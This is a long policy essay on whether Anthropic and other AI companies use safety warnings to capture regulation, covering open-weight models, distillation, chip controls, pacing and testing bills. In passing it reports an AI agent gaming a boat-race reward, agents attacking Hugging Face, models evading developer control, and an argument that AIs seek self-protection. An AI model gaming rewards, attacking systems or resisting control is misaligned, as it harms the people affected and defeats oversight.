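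David Sacks, by then co-chairman of the president's council of science advisers, called the idea "completely unacceptable". He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading closed laboratories, "want the government to eliminate their open source competition".

Ball's post counts against the view that the closed companies care only about safety. He might accept K3's risk but dislikes what such models do to investment, which is a commercial reason for opposing them. A vague official warning about backdoors would also be a pretext, since it would work whether or not anyone had found a backdoor. But Ball had been at OpenAI for only a month and was posting under his own name. Sacks accused both OpenAI and Anthropic, and nothing Ball wrote shows what Anthropic wanted.

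OpenAI's official statements were milder. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said China's advances were "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework, but the company had not explained how it would treat open models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on foreign developers that "steal" from American models. Just Security lists other ideas under discussion, including a national emergency declaration to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, a ban on government use, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. The warning letters closely resemble what Ball had described.

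Start-ups objected first. On 22 July, Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies told the White House that losing foreign models would "entrench incumbents, and function as a tax on intelligence", as quoted by the Atlantic Council. Nearly half of the founders who answered the group's survey used open-weight models in their products.

Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published their letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with most to gain from a crackdown, had not signed. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, along with SpaceX. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had signed by 28 July, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). AI Central counts more than 270 signatories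 within two weeks.

The late signatures reveal little about what OpenAI and Google want. The letter commits nobody to releasing a model, and the investment firm Foundation Capital observes that OpenAI had very little to lose by endorsing it in public and pursuing the opposite aim in private. Anthropic's refusal is more informative, because it drew days of criticism that signing would have prevented. A company using safety as a cover had good reason to sign and keep lobbying. The refusal seems more stubborn than cunning, though Anthropic may have misjudged the reaction.

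### Anthropic's three measures

On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by Amodei, who wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said a ban on their use by American businesses would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

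His main fear is that an authoritarian government builds stronger models than America's and uses them for conquest or repression. This danger exists whether or not the weights are open, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, and he thinks open weights may carry more of these risks than closed ones. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

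Responding on his technology blog, Techdirt (2026), Mike Masnick paraphrased Anthropic's position as leaving open-weight models legal but banning "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". One can test this by checking whether each measure burdens harmless open models while sparing dangerous closed ones.

Masnick concedes that export controls on chips aren't aimed at a business model. The controls limit Chinese developers whether or not those developers publish their weights, and don't stop Meta, Mistral or an American start-up from publishing a model. They also fit Amodei's fear of authoritarian governments. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so Anthropic would gain from the controls even if it had never thought about competition.

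A developer can distill a stronger model by sending it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. This takes much less computing power than learning the same things from scratch. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation campaigns, and blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, the maker of GLM. Moonshot attributes the gains of its K3 model to changes in architecture.

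Masnick argues that cracking down on distillation adds nothing to safety, because tests would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it. This is a good objection if the danger is misuse by criminals, but it doesn't answer Amodei's fear of authoritarian governments. American tests won't cover a model that the Chinese army keeps to itself, and distillation helps China get around the chip controls. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones.

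Still, this is the measure that most directly protects Anthropic's income, and Amodei asks only for unspecified "policy interventions". Open-model advocates told Axios that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions even on models that developers built independently. The International Center for Law and Economics notes that the conduct the government complained of involved fraudulent access to models and smuggled chips, not open weights. Penalties for fraud would be a narrower remedy that leaves honest open-weight developers alone. The letter's signatories also accept "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction, and Amodei says this is what he means, so on paper the two sides are close. Masnick goes further than the signatories, arguing that learning from another model's answers is no more theft than reading a book. He adds that Anthropic is badly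 placed to complain, having paid a large settlement to authors for building a library of pirated books.

Masnick accepts that compulsory tests would also apply to Claude, but he fears they would become paperwork that only the largest companies can afford. Amodei supports proposals that exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. A developer that can train a model as large as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, can presumably pay for a test.

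The harder problem is deciding what counts as passing a safety test. Suppose a closed model and an open one both contain the information needed to make a pathogen more contagious, and both refuse to give it. A tester can pass the closed model if its filters and monitoring work, but has to fail the open one on the assumption that somebody will remove its refusals. The test would then effectively ban open models above a certain level of ability, which every competitive open model might reach as models improve.

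Masnick's paraphrase is therefore partly right about where the testing rule could lead. But the rule would be a pretext only if the danger were invented or the pass mark unreasonably strict. If a model could help an amateur cause a pandemic, nobody should publish it, however much Anthropic profits. Amodei wants to use the tests to settle whether open models are riskier, and he cites research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training methods that may make them safer. An independent tester would have to set the pass mark, because companies that sell closed models would profit from a strict one.

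A test also has to be enforceable. Tech Policy Press argues that American law could be applied to Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, so a model that failed would disappear from ordinary use, though not from offshore servers. Amodei accepts that effective testing would need to be global and include China. Until China agrees, tests would do more to keep dangerous models away from businesses than from determined attackers. That is close to his own objection to a ban.

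Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, not even an old one whose abilities are already available elsewhere, and this counts against it more than anything in its proposals. The Manhattan Institute says the leading laboratories keep old models closed partly because they fear distillation. It suggests a trade in which competition law would let laboratories cooperate against distillation and other security threats if they released capable open-weight models on a schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Anthropic's refusal to supply a public good is different from stopping others from supplying it, but a company that accepted this trade would be more credible about safety.

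### What the signatories sell

For Anthropic and OpenAI, open-weight models are the kind of substitute that Stigler expected an industry to oppose, but they complement what most of the signatories sell. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia gains more from many small builders than from a handful of closed laboratories. Meta's free Llama models undercut its closed rivals without reducing its advertising revenue. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers on which customers run open models. Palantir, also a signatory, had announced on 1 July that it would work with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for government agencies.

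The letter matches these interests fairly closely. It calls for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, much of which Nvidia and the cloud companies would sell. It doesn't mention chip export controls, the one measure on Amodei's list that would directly reduce Nvidia's sales. Its treatment of distillation suits firms that use the technique to train their own models, but OpenAI also signed the letter, after accusing DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models.

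The signatories' arguments are just as suspect as Anthropic's by the standard critics apply to the company. The interests on the two sides roughly cancel out, so the remaining question is how dangerous the models are. Some people with a smaller stake also want open weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

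### What the government did

By early December 2026 Washington had restricted Chinese developers' access to computing power, but had not restricted open weights as such.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese open-weight models in American business | Not in force |
| Sanctions for distillation | Bessent threatened them in July; none followed |
| Ban in government systems | Covers DeepSeek in civilian agencies; the Pentagon already had its own |
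| Public disclosure by firms that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
| Safety tests before release | Voluntary, for the most capable closed American models only |
| Tighter chip controls | New limits on remote access since 19 November |

The Department of Homeland Security signed the order against DeepSeek on 24 July, the day the Nvidia letter appeared, but the order became public only in October. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026) notes that the order does not restrict purely commercial use and gives no evidence. The disclosure plan would require companies that use Chinese AI, such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, to say so on their websites. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes the plan as an attempt to discourage the use of Chinese models without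 new restrictions.

On testing, the closed companies got the opposite of what Sacks accused them of wanting. In August the White House asked makers of closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities to submit them for government tests before release, and exempted American open-weight models (Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The exemption also deserves scrutiny as possible regulatory capture, because it spares the models that nobody can recall after release. It came less than two weeks after the Nvidia letter. The timing alone doesn't prove that the letter caused it, and a White House official told Reuters that strong support for open-weight models was long-standing policy. But Nvidia clearly has influence. Trump and Vice President Vance intervened in November to help Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive,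 partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models, according to people cited in HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*.

The chip rule comes closest to what Anthropic asked for. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Guidance of 1 December gives some operators already providing such services until 17 February 2027 to get permission. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is already late, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation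 themselves. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can take over.

China, which has no interest in protecting OpenAI or Anthropic from competition, may restrict open weights more directly than the United States has. On 16 October its government proposed export controls on advanced AI models and immediately required companies to register certain transfers abroad (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). The draft's thresholds include two trillion parameters (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026), which Moonshot's K3 exceeds. It isn't yet clear whether posting weights online would count as an export. If it does, Moonshot may need the government's permission to publish its next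 flagship model.

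## The case of Anthropic

Critics now direct the charge at Anthropic more than at any other company. Amodei and some of his employees publicly give odds that AI will destroy humanity. The company sells access to closed models, so restrictions on open-weight models would hurt its competitors. It also kept asking for regulation after OpenAI changed its mind. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* likens regulatory capture to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. It argues that AI companies would use concern about safety for the same purpose.

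An honest company could also fit this description. If its leaders believed that AI might kill everyone, they would say so, keep their models' weights private and ask for rules. Better evidence of Anthropic's motives is which rules it asked for and what it did when acting on its beliefs would cost it money.

### The exchange of October 2025

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a talk that autumn at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and published it in his newsletter on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who turn on the light today, he says, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

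Clark said that Anthropic's newest model, Sonnet 4.5, sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. He also recalled a boat-racing game from 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI. The AI steering the boat never finished the race. It kept driving in circles and setting the boat on fire, because hitting the same barrel repeatedly earned more points. Clark thought that language models still had this problem and were beginning to help design their successors.

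His requests were mild. He wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and urged the public to force companies to share data about jobs, users' mental health and misbehaving models. He didn't ask for licences or for limits on anyone's models.

Two passages from Clark support his accusers' case. Shortly before he describes his fear, he calls Sonnet 4.5 "excellent at coding", which promotes the model. He also says that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and that people should have ideas ready because a crisis will surely come. A cynic can read this as a plan to exploit a scare, but anyone who expects a disaster would want to prepare for it, and Clark published the remark himself.

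David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

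Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's role in state legislation. The company claims to have helped pass three of all the AI bills that states have considered, two of them after his post.

A week later Amodei replied on the company's website. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He said that damaging start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them are its customers. He also said Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

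The point about customers is only a partial answer, because the start-ups that buy Claude are mostly not the ones that would compete with it. The exemption does protect would-be competitors, at least until they grow. Amodei's reply also doesn't mention extinction, although Clark's talk about a creature had started the quarrel. Amodei opened by agreeing with Vice President Vance, then listed Anthropic's government work, including a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. It is odd that he didn't appeal to fear here if that was Anthropic's main tool for influencing officials.

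### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic's policy requests have become more demanding. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the company asked the White House for tighter controls on chip exports and for national-security tests of AI models. That year it focused on transparency laws. In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough, and that governments should test frontier models, as they do aircraft, and block any that fall short of high safety standards.

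| Request | Whom it would bind | Cost to Anthropic | Rivals it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Sellers of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Almost none | Chinese developers |
| Transparency laws such as SB 53 | Large developers | Small, since it already published a safety framework | Other large developers, slightly |
| Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Outside tests, fines tied to worldwide revenue, possible blocks on its models | Developers of similar size, and challengers with very large budgets |
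| Draft federal bill, October 2026 | The largest developers | Tests and reports, offset by relief from some state rules | The same companies |
| Limits on the pace of development, autumn 2026 | All American frontier companies | Slower progress on new models | Companies trying to catch up |

Anthropic's support for chip controls fits the accusation best. Anthropic buys chips and doesn't sell them, so the controls cost it almost nothing and hold back competitors that charge much less. But Amodei also has a reason unrelated to competition, because he thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. His refusal to sell to Chinese companies is some evidence that he believes this.

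Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) exempts ordinary start-ups, but a challenger that spends more than $1 billion a year on research would have to comply even if it had not yet sold anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the framework's fines would rise with repeated violations. These fines could hurt Anthropic badly if it broke the rules, because its revenue is among the highest in the industry.

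In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the conditions for blocking a model:

- The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and great enough to cost over $1 billion or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
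- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

Under the draft bill, outside evaluators would examine each developer periodically and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

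The draft is much weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. A manufacturer has to show that a new aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, whereas under the draft the government would have to convince a judge that a model was about to cause a disaster. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one. A bill weaker than its main rival in the House barely meets that condition, if at all.

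Anthropic had a reasonable motive for wanting a judge involved. Amodei's June essay asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the government had acted against the company twice that year. But the clause that involves a judge would also make it hard to stop a dangerous Anthropic model. If Congress passed the draft instead of something stronger, the result would look more like what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture than like a barrier against start-ups.

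### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has, he writes, been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it helps build its own successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this prediction.

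He thinks the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because studying the models of that time to prevent today's dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now because current models can teach researchers a great deal. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders confirm it is, without stopping training altogether.

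His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training and report incidents. Bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed to this step at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
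3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Altman agreed the same day, saying that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support.

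In June Anthropic had already raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. At the end of July AI company employees published an open letter on pacing, which the writer Jasmine Sun, speaking on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, lists among the events that led up to the September debate. The letter makes it less likely that Amodei invented pacing to promote his share sale. It also gave him a commercial reason to respond, because companies compete hard for researchers and Anthropic had just lost one over this issue.

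President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler would have answered that they seek regulation because they expect to profit from it. Il Foglio applies the same idea to the embedded evaluators. It argues that the "preacher and the bootlegger are one and the same", because a rule that Anthropic imposes on itself gives it an advantage only if the state extends the rule to its rivals.

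This is a good reason for suspicion, but a sincere company would also want the rule extended to other companies, since evaluators at Anthropic can't prevent an accident at OpenAI. OpenAI volunteered, even though it is the rival Anthropic would most like to burden.

The cost and independence of the evaluators are more worrying. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The yearly cost is $200 million, or about 0.25% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. Smaller developers would presumably pay less, but a law that required anything on this scale would ruin many of them. The contract also gives Accenture a reason to please Anthropic. METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. But the article reports that METR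 gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

### The antitrust question

American companies could violate antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output. If the court found that the agreement only restricted output, the agreement would be illegal regardless of the companies' reasons. If it was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Joint safety research is therefore much less risky, provided each company still sets its own timetable. Embedded evaluators require no agreement among competitors.

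Amodei acknowledged the problem and suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. Critics call the result a cartel, and it would resemble one in that each company could spend less on racing and keep selling its existing models for longer. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The danger to customers would depend on what a waiver allowed. Letting companies agree on safety tests under government supervision would be much less harmful than letting them discuss prices or release dates in private.

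### Sacks's reply and the race

In a post that Townhall (2026) reproduces, Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that their two companies are the frontier, that they claim their lead is growing, and that they don't need anyone's permission. He thought they had ordinary business reasons to do it, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring enormous lawsuits. If they didn't slow down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

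The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses business while its rival creates the same danger. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company puts its own loss from a catastrophe at $1 trillion and faces the following choices.

| What the companies do | Company's profit | Chance of catastrophe | Profit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | $100 billion | 10% | $0 |
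| It slows, the rival races | $40 billion | 9% | −$50 billion |
| It races, the rival slows | $150 billion | 9% | $60 billion |
| Both slow | $90 billion | 2% | $70 billion |

This company most wants both companies to slow down, but it would rather race than slow down alone. Even though its fear is sincere, it will keep racing until it can trust its rival to slow down too. Sacks's test therefore doesn't work, because a failure to slow down could mean either that Amodei was insincere or that he didn't trust OpenAI. The example also explains why Amodei begins with evaluators, who could tell each company what the other is doing.

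The result depends heavily on the 9%. If one company's restraint reduced the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 3%, slowing alone would be worth $10 billion and racing would be worth nothing. Such an effect is more plausible because, as Sacks observes, only two companies are at the frontier, so if one slowed down, the other would be under less pressure to rush. A company with a lead can also slow down without falling behind for as long as the lead lasts, and no antitrust law prevents it from deciding on its own to do so.

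Sacks is therefore right about a delay of weeks or a few months, but Amodei wants an extra year or two. The best Chinese models are months behind, so if only OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, others could overtake them before the first extra year was over.

Both companies have made shorter delays without anyone's permission. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer and again in September. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei's 30 November post announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That is roughly what Sacks asked for, though he could say it was just good business.

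The announcement accompanied a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes a law based on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. According to Hot Air, companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block training as well as release. Amodei's public proposal in November was therefore much stricter than the bill Anthropic had been circulating in October.

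A speed limit would be hard to enforce. The New Indian Express points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The limit would constrain Anthropic's business plan, which relies on using AI to build better AI, but it would also help whoever was ahead when it took effect stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf welcomes regulation but doesn't want the industry to police itself.

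### Two conflicts with Washington

The dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 arose because Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by banning the company from Pentagon work and designating it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a separate designation stand while the case continued.

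Anthropic had valued the government as a customer. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its refusal put the $200 million agreement and its standing with other military suppliers at risk, so it is credible evidence that Anthropic takes some of its limits seriously. But those limits concern civil liberties and the reliability of weapons. The refusal is little evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders believe AI could cause human extinction, and the government wasn't punishing them for warning about it.

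The restriction in June is weaker evidence. Export controls kept two of Anthropic's models offline from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. As far as is known, Anthropic hadn't refused the government anything in this case. Officials had reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release as well, so the restriction doesn't look like retaliation for Anthropic's opinions. But it shows that a company can lose sales when its model is thought to be dangerous. Anthropic's October draft bill would take such decisions away from every agency and give them to a judge, which suggests that the company didn't want this to happen again.

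### The pledge to pause

Anthropic had also promised to restrain itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it must have as its models become more dangerous, and earlier versions committed it to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, two days before Amodei's statement on the Pentagon. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the commitment and would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

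The race argument supports the change, since a pause by one company may achieve little when a rival is close behind. But Anthropic knew that when it made the promise. A pledge that lapses whenever a competitor is close offers no protection when companies are most tempted to cut corners. In his November essay, Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders could check compliance with a written commitment much more easily than they can check what the company believes.

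### A lie, a convenient belief or a side effect

There is little evidence that Anthropic's leaders are lying about AI's risks. Amodei writes in the November essay that he was already working on those risks in 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic, and Coxon says that executives admit more fear in private than in public. No internal document or former employee has shown that Anthropic's leaders secretly think AI is safe. But the company's gains are more than a side effect, because its leaders choose which rules to ask for and when to make exceptions for themselves.

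Anthropic's choices fit a sincere but convenient belief. It readily asks for chip controls that cost it almost nothing, and for transparency about safety plans it already publishes, but it wants an industry-wide agreement before accepting a long slowdown. When it drafted a law that could stop its own models, it set a high threshold for using it, and it gave up its promise to pause when keeping it might have meant falling behind. Exceptions like the refusal to give way to the Pentagon, the lost sales to Chinese companies and the six-week delay would be hard to explain if profit were all that mattered.

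These choices all rest on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". When researchers join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to match the embedded evaluators supports his account. But the strategy works best for the company in front, so his theory of AI safety also gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead. He admits in the November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

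## What a speaker's motives show about an argument

Anthropic's leaders may believe what suits them and still be right. A critic who finds a motive behind a warning therefore has to explain what the motive shows about the danger. That depends on whether the speaker offers an argument or asks people to take his word.

Steve Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself. A reader can look for flaws in that argument without knowing who wrote it or who paid him. When Samuel Marks of Anthropic writes that the company's senior employees worry more than its junior ones, he is giving testimony that outsiders can't check, so his employer matters in judging how far to trust it.

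Many warnings contain both reasoning and reporting. In his call for a slowdown, Amodei reasoned about AI that helps build its successors and reported that such AI was already speeding up progress. A reader can accept his reasoning without believing his report.

Motives matter somewhat even when anyone can check the arguments, because the speaker chooses which arguments to present. A lobbyist can give a senator ten sound arguments and leave out an eleventh that favours the other side. The senator won't discover the omission by checking the ten, so he has to ask the lobbyist's opponents.

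### The genetic fallacy and the ad hominem

A person commits the genetic fallacy if he accepts or rejects a claim only because of where it came from. Two examples are "AI companies spread this idea, so it is false" and "Turing had this idea, so it is true". In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis mocked the related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. A critic does the same if he attributes the executives' fear to their shares before showing that the fear is unfounded.

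An ad hominem argument attacks the person who holds a view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a "circumstantial" version, in which someone alleges that a person holds a position out of self-interest rather than because of good evidence. In its example, factory owners produce studies finding that their pollution is within legal limits. People may reject the studies as self-serving, although the studies could be sound.

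Some philosophers use "circumstantial" for a different charge, that a speaker's conduct contradicts his words. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, therefore call the accusation of self-interest the "bias type". In their example, Wilma argues that reports about acid rain exaggerate the problem, and Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. They think Bob's remark is useful, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about her job. But it doesn't refute her argument, and people easily mistake such a remark for one that settles the matter.

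If Wilma said instead that acid rain was a serious problem, Bob could still use her job against her by asking why she worked for a company that caused it. AI executives are in at least as awkward a position. They seem to be protecting sales if they call their products safe. If they call them dangerous, some critics accuse them of advertising, and others, such as David Sacks, have asked why they don't just slow down. A critic who would have distrusted the executives whatever they said hasn't learned anything new by distrusting what they did say.

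Krabbe and Walton's solution is to let a charge of bias shift the burden of proof to the accused, as long as the accused can meet it. Wilma could cite an investigation by an independent agency. Anthropic could do something similar once Britain's AISI had tested Mythos Preview.

The charge matters most when people have to rely on someone's word, as a jury relies on a witness. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) lists questions to ask about an attack of this general kind, including whether the speaker's argument depends on his credibility, and whether the attacker concludes that the speaker's credibility is doubtful or that what he says is false. Walton's example is a child who answers a parent's lecture on the dangers of smoking with "You smoke yourself". The child has a reason to question the parent's sincerity, but the parent's habit has no bearing on whether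 smoking damages lungs.

Critics of AI companies can reply that they seldom make the crude mistake. Hitchcock argues in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that hardly anybody does. In a 2005 talk he discusses, a Canadian climate scientist claimed on a slide that almost all criticism of climate predictions was backed by "people with much to lose if policies are changed". When Hitchcock asked him what the audience should conclude, the scientist agreed that he had meant it as a warning to examine the critics' arguments very carefully. Hitchcock considers such a warning legitimate.

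Read this way, most accusations of hype are good advice to be careful. President Trump came closer to the fallacy if he meant his question about industries that seek ruinous regulation as proof that fear of AI is a hoax. In *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, Yap argues that unconscious bias can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. Someone may agree that Amodei's wealth has nothing to do with Omohundro's reasoning and still find the reasoning less convincing when Amodei repeats it.

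### How far a warning should change a belief

Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, explains a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock that fits these cases well. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. If you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose that reason, because a white object would look red too. But you haven't learned that the object is white. Pollock called such a discovery an undercutter, as opposed to a rebutter, which is a reason to think the claim is false.

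Like the red lamp, a motive to warn can weaken the evidence a warning provides. How much it does so depends on how likely the speaker would be to warn if the danger were real, and how likely he would be to warn if it weren't. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates.

If you think there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger, then out of 1,000 possible worlds that all look like ours, you expect 100 to be dangerous and 900 safe. A speaker who would warn with probability 0.9 in either case gives a warning in 90 of the dangerous worlds and 810 of the safe ones. If you hear his warning, you are in one of those 900 worlds. Since 90 of them are dangerous, the chance of danger is still 10%.

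If you think a danger has a 10% chance of being real, then it is real in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds. A speaker who gains by warning might do so with probability 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it isn't. He would then warn in 90 dangerous worlds and 540 safe ones, so his warning should raise your belief to about 14%. Someone who loses by speaking might keep quiet even about a real danger, but would rarely make one up.

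| Speaker | Chance he warns if the danger is real | Chance he warns if it isn't | Your belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns regardless, because it pays | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Has a motive to warn, but also some regard for the facts | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Loses by warning | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Hides real dangers and advertises imaginary ones | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7% |

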